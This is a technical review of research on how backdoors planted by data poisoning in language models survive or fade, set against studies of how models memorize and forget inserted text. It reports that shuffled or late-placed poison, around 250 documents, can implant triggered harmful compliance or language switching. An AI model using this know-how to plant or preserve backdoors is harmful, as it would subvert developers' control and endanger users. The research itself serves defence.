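The datasets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team trained the model on each example once, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 0.00005. They ran each setting five times and highlighted the median. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each response as complying or refusing.

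In the shuffled runs, all the examples came in random order. In the others, the team mixed the poisoned examples and the refusals in one block, either before or after all the ordinary instructions. These blocks are short. The table gives the number of training steps in a block and the number of clean steps that follow when the block comes first, calculated from the batch size.

| Poisoned examples | Steps in the block | Clean steps afterwards (1,000 examples in total) | Clean steps afterwards (10,000 in total) | Clean steps afterwards (100,000 in total) |
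|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 30 | 311 | 3,124 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 25 | 306 | 3,119 |
| 250 | 15.6 | 16 | 297 | 3,109 |

To compare placements, the team plotted one attack success rate (ASR) per finished run, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total. For early poison, the ASR therefore shows how well the attack still worked after all the clean data. With 100,000 examples, they also tracked the ASR during the clean training steps after an early block of poison.

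### Why shuffled poison worked best

When the team shuffled the poisoned examples into the clean data, the amount of clean data made little difference, even when it ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had an attack success rate of 96%, clean accuracy of 100% and near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

As they did for Pythia, the team fitted a formula to the results:

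ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of about 61% for a dataset of 1,000, 55% for 10,000 and 49% for 100,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because it can never give an ASR above 86% and at least one model exceeded that.

Shuffling probably helps because it spreads the poison over more weight updates. In a dataset of 10,000, 100 shuffled poisoned examples land in about 85 steps, compared with six or seven if they come in a block. The team had already suspected from their Pythia runs that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Shuffling also puts some of the poison close to the end, with little clean data after it. When the same 100 examples are shuffled, the last one comes on average about three steps before training stops.

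Poison at the end was also very effective, provided there were about 100 poisoned examples or more.

### Clean fine-tuning after early poison

Poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the end of fine-tuning, even with only 1,000 examples in total, where no more than about 30 clean steps followed the poisoned block. A late block of 100 poisoned examples did teach the behavior, so the low attack success rate after an early block of the same size comes mostly from forgetting.

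In the runs with 100,000 examples, the team started with 20, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 poisoned examples. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero in every case. The paper gives the length of the clean training as 32,000 steps, which appears to be an error, because 100,000 examples at a batch size of 32 make 3,125 steps and the axis of the team's plot ends at about 3,500.

The clean data that followed the poisoned block contained no triggers, harmful requests or refusals, so it included no correcting or payload-opposing examples. If anything, it trained the model to do what users ask. The backdoor must have faded through overwriting, perhaps with help from weight decay.

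Fine-tuning a control model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, which takes about 31 steps, also lowered its score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop came from the answer format, since the training data had no multiple-choice questions, but the clean data clearly affected much more than the backdoor. The Pythia model poisoned near the end of pretraining showed no comparable loss.

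General damage cannot be the whole explanation, because the shuffled runs with 100,000 examples included the same kind of clean data and still ended with a working backdoor. Poison also seems to last longer when it is spread out, as it appeared to in the from-scratch pretraining runs. With 20 poisoned examples shuffled into 100,000, the model trains on one only about every 156 steps, but the formula predicts an ASR near 50%.

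Later fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into Qwen3-8B, an open model they trained to use software tools. They then fine-tuned it on a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or partly, and in some models the old trigger set off the new payload. Because the second round of data also contained a backdoor, the 56% cannot be compared directly with the result for Llama.

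### The 20-sample puzzle

Souly and colleagues could not explain why, in their runs with 10,000 examples, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Forgetting would produce the opposite result, because about 311 clean steps followed the early examples and none followed the late ones.

It also seems to contradict the finding that early poison is mostly ineffective. Both results can be true if the early examples left a weak backdoor that still sometimes worked after 311 clean steps. After 3,124 clean steps, that backdoor was almost gone as well.

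The late examples differed from the early ones only in coming after the clean fine-tuning. The team therefore suspect that the clean fine-tuning changed the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn. They call this path dependence, meaning that the finished model depends on the order of its training data as well as the content. Late poison also needed more examples to work in the datasets of 10,000 than in those of 1,000, which supports their explanation because the larger datasets put more clean training before the poison.

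One possible explanation comes from the control model, whose refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, rose from 6% to 29%. If ordinary fine-tuning made the model more inclined to refuse, a couple of updates might no longer be enough to teach it to comply. The team did not test this explanation, and the refusal rates come from a single model and 100 questions.

Long training can also make models less adaptable in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining on web text can worsen a model's results after fine-tuning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models with more than 100 million parameters can lose the ability to learn new data efficiently. Both papers concern far more training than 311 small steps. Pythia also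 learned the language switch about equally well at all three pretraining checkpoints, which is evidence against a general loss of plasticity.

The optimizer could produce the same pattern without any path dependence in the weights. The team don't name the optimizer they used for Llama, but Adam is the usual choice. Adam's running averages start at zero, so it scales them up during the first steps, which is called bias correction. In the first step, this moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. *AdamD* (2021) argues that the correction can make early updates larger than intended.

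In the 20-sample runs, all the poisoned samples fit into two steps. At the start of training, those steps have unusually large updates. At the end, Adam's running averages already reflect hundreds of clean batches. With Adam's usual settings, a new gradient contributes only 10% of the average of recent gradients and has most of its effect over the following steps. If poisoned and clean gradients are about the same size, the first poisoned batch moves a model weight by about 10% of the learning rate in its own step and 9% in the next. Training then stops before the remaining 81% of its effect reaches the weights.

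Early Adam steps can matter a great deal. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a few examples per category. Accuracy was 15% with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001, but 74% when the rate climbed to that level over the first 5% of updates and then stayed there.

But Adam's start-up effects don't easily explain why late poison was harder to implant after 10,000 examples than after 1,000. Adam's averages of recent gradients mostly settle within about 30 steps, so they should be similarly settled in both cases.

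Chance may also affect the results, because with so few poisoned examples it matters which ones the model sees. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied the choice of poisoned examples in experiments on Llama-3-8B while keeping their number fixed, and the ASR ranged from 3% to 80% across three backdoors. Souly and colleagues drew new examples for each run, and taking the median of five runs does not fully remove this variation.

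A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations:

- Train the model on between zero and 10,000 clean examples, then on the same 20 poisoned examples in the same order.
- Measure the ASR immediately after the poison, and again after an identical stretch of clean data.
- Repeat the test with Adam's averages reset just before the poison, and with many different sets of 20 examples.

If resetting the optimizer makes late poison work as well as early poison, the optimizer causes the difference. If more clean training still makes the backdoor harder to implant after the reset, the cause is in the weights.

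### Lower learning rates need more poison

The team also tested seven constant learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.00005, on datasets of 10,000 examples with the poisoned examples shuffled throughout. Attacks could reach a high success rate across a range of learning rates, but lower learning rates required more poisoned examples.

They then replaced the constant learning rate with one that started at 0.00005 and decreased linearly. Shuffled poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective because the final updates were small. If the rate fell to zero, the model would have trained on a final block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals at an average of only 1% of the starting rate.

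Early poison remained mostly ineffective under this schedule, even though the model trained on it at the highest learning rates. Linear decay to zero halves the sum of the learning rates across all steps, compared with a constant rate. The learning rates of the clean steps after an early block therefore added up to about half as much as before, yet those steps still undid most of the backdoor.

The team also tested the learning rate on a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which sets the rate as a multiple of a default. The payload was the switch to German, the batch size was one and the dataset had 1,000 examples. With a multiplier of 16, the model needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an ASR of 80%. Lowering the multiplier to 1 raised that number to 90, only 4.5 times as many for a learning rate 16 times lower.

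Like the checkpoint tests on Pythia, these constant-rate tests measure how easily a model learns a backdoor, not how long it lasts.

### Why the pretraining backdoors faded more slowly

The early-poison runs with Llama and the clean-training runs with Pythia used similar numbers of clean steps, but the backdoor nearly vanished in Llama and only weakened in Pythia.

| | Llama, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning | Pythia, poisoned halfway through pretraining | Pythia, poisoned near the end of pretraining |
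|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Compliance with harmful requests | Switch to German | Switch to German |
| Poisoned examples | 20 to 1,000 | Enough for an ASR near 100% | 5,120 |
| Batch | 32 examples | 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | About 0.00007 on the original schedule | 0.000012 |
| Clean steps | About 3,100 | 1,700 to 3,000 | 995 |
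| ASR afterwards | Near zero | Lower, by different amounts | Still working part of the time |

The amount of clean text cannot explain the difference, because Pythia was trained on billions of clean tokens, while 100,000 questions and answers would contain perhaps a few tens of millions. The number of updates may explain some of the gap with the 995-step test, but not the gap with the longer tests.

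Learning rate explains at most part of why the backdoor faded faster in Llama than in Pythia. Llama's rate was about four times Pythia's in the test near the end of pretraining. But if the halfway test followed the original schedule, its rate was slightly higher than Llama's, and that backdoor also faded slowly. These comparisons are rough because the same rate can affect different models differently.

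The clean data may matter more. Llama's clean examples were instructions and answers in the same format as the poisoned ones, so they probably changed many of the weights that the backdoor relied on. Pythia's clean data was varied text, most of it unlike the passages that switched to German. Pythia was also continuing the kind of training it had already done for tens of thousands of steps, while Llama was adjusting to a new, narrower dataset.

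An experiment that trained the same Llama model family more gently fits this explanation. Bouger and colleagues used a slightly lower learning rate of 0.00003 and much larger batches, and the ASR didn't change over the 20 clean steps of their control run. The models they trained to insert or remove backdoors stayed within half a point of the originals on three benchmarks.

The behaviors differ too. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor was a recent exception. A small change in the weights might be enough to bring back the refusals. Pythia had no comparable training against switching languages. It was also trained on more poisoned data, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since clean data almost entirely removed Llama's backdoor even after 1,000 poisoned examples.

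Researchers could test how much the behavior affects persistence by teaching one model both backdoors and then continuing to train it on the same clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on both, but they mixed the poisoned examples throughout the training data each time, so those runs show only how the model learned the two behaviors.

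## Texts inserted in different quarters of pretraining

Nobody appears to have planted the same backdoor early and late in a full pretraining run and compared the finished models. The best-controlled comparison of early and late placement uses ordinary text instead. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of a family of open models and measured how well the models memorized them. Because these texts had no trigger or payload, the results show how models forget text and apply to backdoors only by analogy.

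### One set of texts, six placements

The Hubble models use the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 and train on filtered web text. For the timing experiment, the team trained six models of about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the texts only in the first half of training for one model, only in the second half for another, and only in a different quarter for each of the other four. For comparison, the team also trained a model with the texts spread over the whole run and one without them.

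The batches are the same size as Pythia's, so 100 billion tokens take 48,000 steps. A model that saw the texts only in the first quarter then trained for another 36,000 steps, or about 75 billion tokens, without them. Souly and colleagues compared the decay of their language-switch backdoors over 3,000 clean steps, a twelfth as many.

The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller datasets used fewer levels. The texts with zero copies served as a control, because they came from the same sources as the others and differed only by chance. To keep the counts accurate, the team removed web pages that overlapped heavily with the longer texts and dropped short texts that the web data already contained.

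The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the training data. When the team spread them over the whole run, each batch contained an average of about 17 copies. Putting them all in one quarter raised the average to about 68, and a text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps instead of every 188.

To test memorization of book passages, Wei and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the text. For news, they used pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words, inserted one sentence from each pair, and checked whether the model assigned it a higher probability than the other. A model that has memorized nothing does so about half the time. For biographies of invented people, they gave the model the opening lines and checked whether it could supply the next detail, such as a university or an email address.

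### Early texts faded and late texts stayed

The finished model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining. It had memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout training. Wei and colleagues published the timing results as plots, without a table of scores.

They also tested checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, using Wikipedia passages and news sentences that had been inserted 256 times. In the four models that kept training after the insertions stopped, memorization rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. The models had therefore memorized the early texts to some extent, and later training weakened that memorization.

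The finished model lost the texts inserted in the first quarter of pretraining, even though the higher learning rate at that stage gave them larger updates than texts in the last quarter. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Apart from a short warm-up, it stayed above 85% of its peak during the first quarter, and it was about a quarter of the peak or less during the last.

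Copies were equally dense in the first and last quarters, so density cannot explain the difference between those quarters. The last quarter is harder to compare with the whole run, because its copies were both more recent and four times as dense, and either could have helped the model memorize them.

Each placement has only one model, although each model was tested on many texts. Wei and colleagues also describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized, so a more sensitive test might still detect the early texts. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's long training run, the model did retain a small trace of heavily repeated questions.

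Wei and colleagues recommend that developers put sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it. If backdoors behaved the same way, an attacker would want poisoned documents to appear late in training, and a few hundred of them in the first quarter would have little effect on the finished model.

### Measuring forgetting with privacy attacks

Researchers had studied this kind of forgetting before Hubble, mainly because of privacy. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured how often a privacy attack succeeded on an example a given number of steps after the model last trained on it. They counted the example as forgotten if the success rate was no higher than a chosen limit. One such attack, membership inference, is used to work out whether a particular example was in the training data. Another is used to recover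 a secret string, called a canary, that the researchers planted in the data.

The team trained a speech-recognition model on data that included 20 copies of each canary, then removed the canaries after 50,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess on average. The team also inserted canaries made of random tokens into the training data of a language model with 110 million parameters, with up to 100 copies of each in a single batch. Within 10,000 more steps, the attack did no better than random guessing.

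Repetition slowed forgetting. In an image classifier, examples seen ten times were easier to detect after about 20,000 further steps than examples seen once were after 200. Unusual examples were also forgotten more slowly than typical ones.

Jagielski and colleagues used k-means, a method that sorts data points into a fixed number of clusters, to show that forgetting is not inevitable. If the data has three natural groups but the method may form only two clusters, a single outlier can determine which two groups share a cluster. More data does not undo that grouping, and an attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present.

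A trained network can also retain a trace of a single example indefinitely. An attacker who knows all the training data and its exact order can repeat the training with and without that example and see which result matches the real model. On a small image classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate long after the example was last used in training. An ordinary attacker doesn't know the order, and random variation between runs hides the trace. For the simplified problem of estimating an average from random samples, the researchers proved an upper limit on how far apart two models can be if their first examples differ. After k further steps, the limit is proportional to 1/k, so it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

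However, a model whose weights retain a trace of the poison could differ measurably from one trained without it and still not produce the payload when given the trigger.

### Recency is only part of the explanation

Several findings complicate the rule that models remember what they saw last. In *Position*, a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that Pythia's developers predicted the model would memorize later data better, but their first tests found no effect of order. They add that later studies with more refined methods, including *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, supported the prediction.

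Biderman and colleagues also write that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. They suggest that early in training a model has plenty of spare capacity but can't yet process language well enough to store exact passages, while later it has less room left. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because the study they cite is about membership inference, which measures whether an attacker can detect that a text was in the training data, not whether the model can recite it. Souly and colleagues' checkpoint tests on Pythia don't settle the question, since their earliest checkpoint was 24% of the way through training.

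A model could learn a text well early in training and still forget it before training ends. Biderman and colleagues cite measurements from LLM360, a project that publishes fully open models, in which memorization jumped at the end of training and models gradually forgot earlier data unless they saw it again.

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, disagree with Hubble about where to put sensitive data. They tentatively recommend the middle of training, because the examples that models memorized early tended to stay memorized. They found the most memorization early and at the very end, and the least midway. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the text a model memorizes early keeps recurring in the data. Wei and colleagues largely ruled out such recurrence in Hubble by choosing the texts at random and removing matching web pages, so their result is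 better evidence about text that appears early and then never again.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and swapped in several thousand new documents, most of them only once. The official model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, served as the control. Whether a document appeared early or late in the stage made almost no difference in the finished model.

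Early and late documents ended with about the same gain in their own average log-probability per token, roughly 0.018. Across the checkpoints, the gain for documents from the first 4,000 steps peaked at 0.084, but only 21% of it remained at the end. For documents after step 20,000, the gain peaked at 0.022 and 82% remained. The learning rate in this stage fell steadily to zero, so training on late documents raised their log-probability only slightly, but the gain had little time to fade. Banaei and colleagues warn that this balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. In Hubble, the rate stopped at a tenth of its peak and the early texts had longer to fade, which may be why late texts had the stronger effect at the end.

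### Dilution and the constant number of poisoned documents

Hubble's other main result seems to contradict the experiments on backdoors. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set needed more copies of a text to memorize it equally well. They concluded that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data. Souly and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about poison, since about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor regardless of how much clean data surrounded them.

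The disagreement has practical consequences. If backdoors dilute as memorized text does, a developer gains some protection simply by training on more data.

All 250 poisoned documents teach the same behavior, so the fair comparison is with a Hubble text that has 256 copies, not one that appears once. The table shows how well a simple membership inference attack worked on the two Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text is more predictable to the model than a randomly chosen text that the team left out, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

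| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Test questions, 1B model | Test questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
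| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

#### A threshold can hide dilution

With 256 copies, the attack is almost perfect even on the smaller model, although the copies are about 2 billion tokens apart on average. This measure therefore cannot show much dilution at that dose. The scores vary much more between 4 and 64 copies.

The test for the gibberish backdoor could also miss a partial weakening. With 250 poisoned documents, even the model with the weakest backdoor ended far above Souly and colleagues' threshold for a successful attack, so extra clean data could have weakened the backdoor a good deal and the attack would still have counted as successful. The curves for different amounts of data also overlapped less consistently with 250 documents, which may be a sign of some dilution.

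This explanation is well supported but probably incomplete. Perplexity is itself a graded measure, and with 500 documents the curves overlapped throughout training. If clean data strongly diluted this backdoor, the curves should have separated.

#### Larger models need fewer copies

The larger models in Souly and colleagues' main experiment also trained on more data, so they may have made up for dilution by learning more from each document. The Hubble scores show that larger models do learn more. For book passages, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.732 with 16 copies, while the 1-billion-parameter model needed 64 copies to reach 0.730.

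Model size could therefore explain much of why the required number of poisoned documents stayed nearly constant from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But 250 documents also worked when Souly and colleagues quadrupled the data and kept the model the same, which model size cannot explain. The data increase in Hubble was similar, at fivefold, so the size of the increase doesn't explain the conflicting results either.

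#### Many documents can teach one simple behavior

A model that produces gibberish after a trigger only has to learn that almost any token may follow, whereas reciting a passage requires storing a particular sequence of words. Learning to produce gibberish may therefore require so little from each document that additional clean data hardly matters.

Some evidence shows that a model learns what documents have in common as it trains on more of them. The Hubble models assigned higher probability to biographies they had never seen after training on others with the same template. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect with scientific papers. Papers they never inserted gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers from the same source. Papers inserted once gained only 0.023 more.

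Related documents don't always help. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of multiple-choice questions, and the models did no better than chance on the originals. Poison may be easier to learn than a passage because poisoned documents share a behavior, but neither team tested whether sharing a behavior also makes poison resistant to dilution.

#### A rare trigger is not enough

The explanation with the least support is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so clean training may leave the backdoor intact while it overwrites ordinary passages. The canaries Jagielski and colleagues put into their language model were random tokens, which ordinary text is just as unlikely to contain, yet the model forgot them within 10,000 steps. The language-switch backdoor in Pythia also weakened during clean training despite its rare trigger. However, the canary result comes from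 a very small model trained on the canaries in only one batch, so rarity may still offer some protection under other conditions.

Researchers could measure dilution and placement together by adding a backdoor to the Hubble design. They would train models of one size on 100 and 500 billion tokens, insert between 50 and 500 poisoned documents in different quarters of training, and record the probability of the payload and whether the attack succeeds. If the backdoor dilutes, the models trained on more data will need more poisoned documents to reach the same probability. If early poison fades as early passages did, the backdoor inserted in the first quarter will be the weakest at the end of training.

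## How fast newly inserted facts fade during pretraining

The Hubble models were tested at checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting after every step. They inserted invented facts into a pretraining run and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability almost at once, and ordinary training then reversed much of the gain. Later studies have built on this method and revised some of the conclusions. Like the Hubble results, these findings apply to backdoors only by analogy.

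### Invented facts in a real pretraining run

The team used the first generation of OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and restored the optimizer's averages. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as in Pythia.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models trained on 40 of the passages once. They trained on another 40 ten times as exact copies, 100 steps apart, and on the last 40 ten times at the same intervals but in different words. Training then continued on ordinary text for about 1,500 steps.

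The team tested each passage with 15 sentences that had their endings removed. Five came directly from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine several facts. After each step, they recorded the log probability the model assigned to the correct ending.

### Effectivity and retainability

Adam spreads the effect of a batch over the following steps, so the log probability peaks a little after the exposure. The team looked for the highest value within 50 steps. Effectivity is the gain from one exposure:

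effectivity = log probability at the peak − log probability just before the exposure

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = (log probability t steps after the last peak − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

Suppose a model sees a fact once, and the log probability of the fact's ending rises from −8 to −5, then falls to −6. The effectivity is 3. The model has kept 2 of the 3 units it gained, so the retainability is 2/3. The ending's probability, however, went from 0.03% to 0.67% and then down to 0.25%, so only about a third of that increase is left. Retainability can therefore be high even when the model has become much less likely to produce the fact. Chang and colleagues did not test what the models wrote.

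### The forgetting curve

When the team plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps, the points lay close to a straight line. Between steps t₁ and t₂,

change in retainability ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The slope a is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. For exact copies in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, a is 0.25 when the test sentences come directly from the passage. The fitted line gives a retainability of about 85% after 10 steps, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000. It reaches zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens.

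Retainability falls logarithmically with training steps, much as the attack success rate did in Pythia. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, a term that better describes the probability of the fact, which shrinks by a fixed factor with every tenfold increase in steps. If the peak gain is 3 and the slope is 0.25, each tenfold increase lowers the log probability by 0.75, which multiplies the probability by about 0.47.

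The point where the gain vanishes is an extrapolation to about 17 times the length of the measurements, and a small change in the slope moves it a long way. The table gives the slopes and vanishing points for sentences taken directly from the passages, with the team's token figures converted into steps.

| Model | Tokens seen before | Batch size | Slope, copies | Slope, paraphrases | Gain vanishes, copies | Gain vanishes, paraphrases |
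|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 170 billion | 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 24,000 steps | 52,000 steps |
| 7B | 500 billion | 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 25,000 steps | 56,000 steps |
| 7B | 1.5 trillion | 2,048 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 93,000 steps | 270,000 steps |
| 7B | 170 billion | 128 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 33,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
| 7B | 500 billion | 128 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 11,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
| 7B | 1.5 trillion | 128 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 16,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
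| 1B | 500 billion | 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 9,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
| 1B | 1.5 trillion | 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 14,000 steps | 13,000 steps |

The figures for the 1B model agree with the Hubble result. Hubble's models of about the same size had forgotten the texts from the first quarter of training by the end, 36,000 steps later. If the language-switch backdoor faded as the 7B curve shows for copies at 500 billion tokens, poison from the middle of Pythia's pretraining would also be gone within the remaining 72,000 steps. This prediction is weak because the Pythia backdoors did not all follow one curve.

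### Training stage and model size

More pretraining did not make the models better at picking up new facts. Effectivity was about the same after 170 billion tokens of pretraining as after 1.5 trillion, even when the team trained all three 7B checkpoints at the same learning rate. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for poison in tests on Pythia.

When the learning rate was the same at every checkpoint, forgetting was no slower late in training (the slopes for copies were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35). The 7B model seemed to forget more slowly at the last checkpoint under its scheduled learning rate, but that rate was also much lower there.

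*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) takes the opposite view of late training. It argues that a model relies on fewer of its internal memory units as pretraining goes on, so new knowledge tends to overwrite the same units repeatedly. Its experiments trained checkpoints on text from a new domain, which is harder than learning a few added passages. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

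Model size made a clearer difference. At the same learning rate, each exposure raised the log probability more in the 7B model than in the 1B model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern over a wider range of model sizes in *Octen-WebGR*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to name the web page that a search query leads to. In one test, which used a set of 8 million pages, they trained the models on each query twice. The log probability of the correct page rose by an average of 1.5 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 5.5 in the one with 14 billion.

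Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model forgets because it runs out of capacity. They compared models trained on 8 million and 32 million pages, using only examples followed by the same amount of training. The extra pages caused no additional loss in the part of the task that was equally hard in both cases. Forgetting depended on how much training came after an example. They used no weight decay, so the forgetting came from overwriting.

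### Why larger batches seem to slow forgetting

Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. An inserted passage then made up a larger share of its batch, and each exposure taught the model more. But the gain was predicted to vanish after far fewer tokens. For a 7B model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, the gain from repeated copies of a passage was predicted to last 2.8 billion further tokens, down from about 105 billion. The team concluded that large batches protect a model against forgetting.

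Most of that 37-fold difference comes from counting in tokens, because a small batch makes 16 times as many weight updates over the same amount of text. The vanishing point fell only from 25,000 to 11,000 when counted in steps, and at the 170-billion-token checkpoint it came later with the small batch. The team also reset the optimizer's averages for the small-batch runs, which made the first steps unstable.

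Xu and colleagues tested batch size more directly. They predicted how much the model had forgotten about an example from the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. In their 0.6-billion-parameter model, they varied the batch from half to four times the usual size and scaled the learning rate with it. As the sum grew from 0.035 to 0.21, 67% to 72% of the gain survived, whatever the batch size.

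Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how many updates follow an example and how large they are. At a fixed learning rate, a model trained with larger batches can train on more text for the same amount of forgetting. This evidence comes from fine-tuning on a single narrow task, but it agrees with the OLMo results when those are measured in steps. Without the batch size and learning rate, the number of clean tokens is a poor guide to how far a backdoor should have faded.

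### Exact copies and paraphrases

Exact copies gave the 7B OLMo model a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences. But the model forgot the exact copies faster, and by step 2,000 the gains from both were similar. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason removing duplicates from training data helps.

Paraphrases did not always fade more slowly than copies. In the 1B model at 500 billion tokens, they faded slightly faster. In the 7B model with the small batch size, paraphrases and copies faded at almost the same rate.

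*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how batch size affects the learning itself. The researchers inserted recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports into the training of OLMo 2 models at each of 100 steps. With 64 sequences per batch, the 7B model got better at drawing inferences from the documents for about 20 exposures to exact copies, then got sharply worse. It kept improving for about 40 exposures when the original was rotated with nine paraphrases. At a batch size of 256, exact copies worked almost as well as the rotation.

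The team then repeated the test with OLMo 2's original data, schedule and optimizer state at a batch size of 1,024. Paraphrases gave no consistent advantage in this setup, but adding blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions and answers about the same documents raised accuracy on multiple-choice inference questions from 42% to 49%. The team did no clean training afterwards, so these results concern learning rather than forgetting.

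In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge to the idea that varied examples last longer. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model one invented fact and then ten others, one after another. For both the original fact and the later ones, they used either repeated statements or 24 varied examples. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly.

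| Training on the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the facts trained on after the original had a very large effect on how well the original survived, but varying the original itself made no clear difference. The setting is far from pretraining, since the model trained on one example at a time and only on invented facts. Still, the result suggests that the data after an insertion can matter more than the form of the insertion.

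### The spacing threshold

If the gain from seeing a fact disappears after a certain number of training steps, the model can build on what remains of it only if the fact appears again before then. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows this the learnability threshold. They suggest that it explains why models know popular facts and miss obscure ones, however long they train.

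Suppose each exposure to a fact adds one unit, which then fades along the line for copies in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens. If the fact returns every 1,000 steps, the total just after an exposure eventually levels off at about 3.4 units. With a gap of 10,000 steps it levels off at about 1.1, and with any gap over 25,000 it never exceeds 1. Most of the benefit of repetition is therefore gone well before the gap reaches the threshold.

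Studies of real facts broadly support the link with frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. But a strict threshold is too simple, since the 1-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts with only 1 to 10 mentions and forgot some with more than 1,000. Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between facts, for instance because related facts elsewhere in the data can reinforce them.

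The pattern of the gaps may matter as well as their average length. *FOREVER* (2026) describes experiments in which a model trained again on old data at intervals while learning new tasks. With the same total amount of repeated training, growing intervals preserved more of the earlier learning than equal or shrinking ones.

### What the curves predict for gaps between poisoned documents

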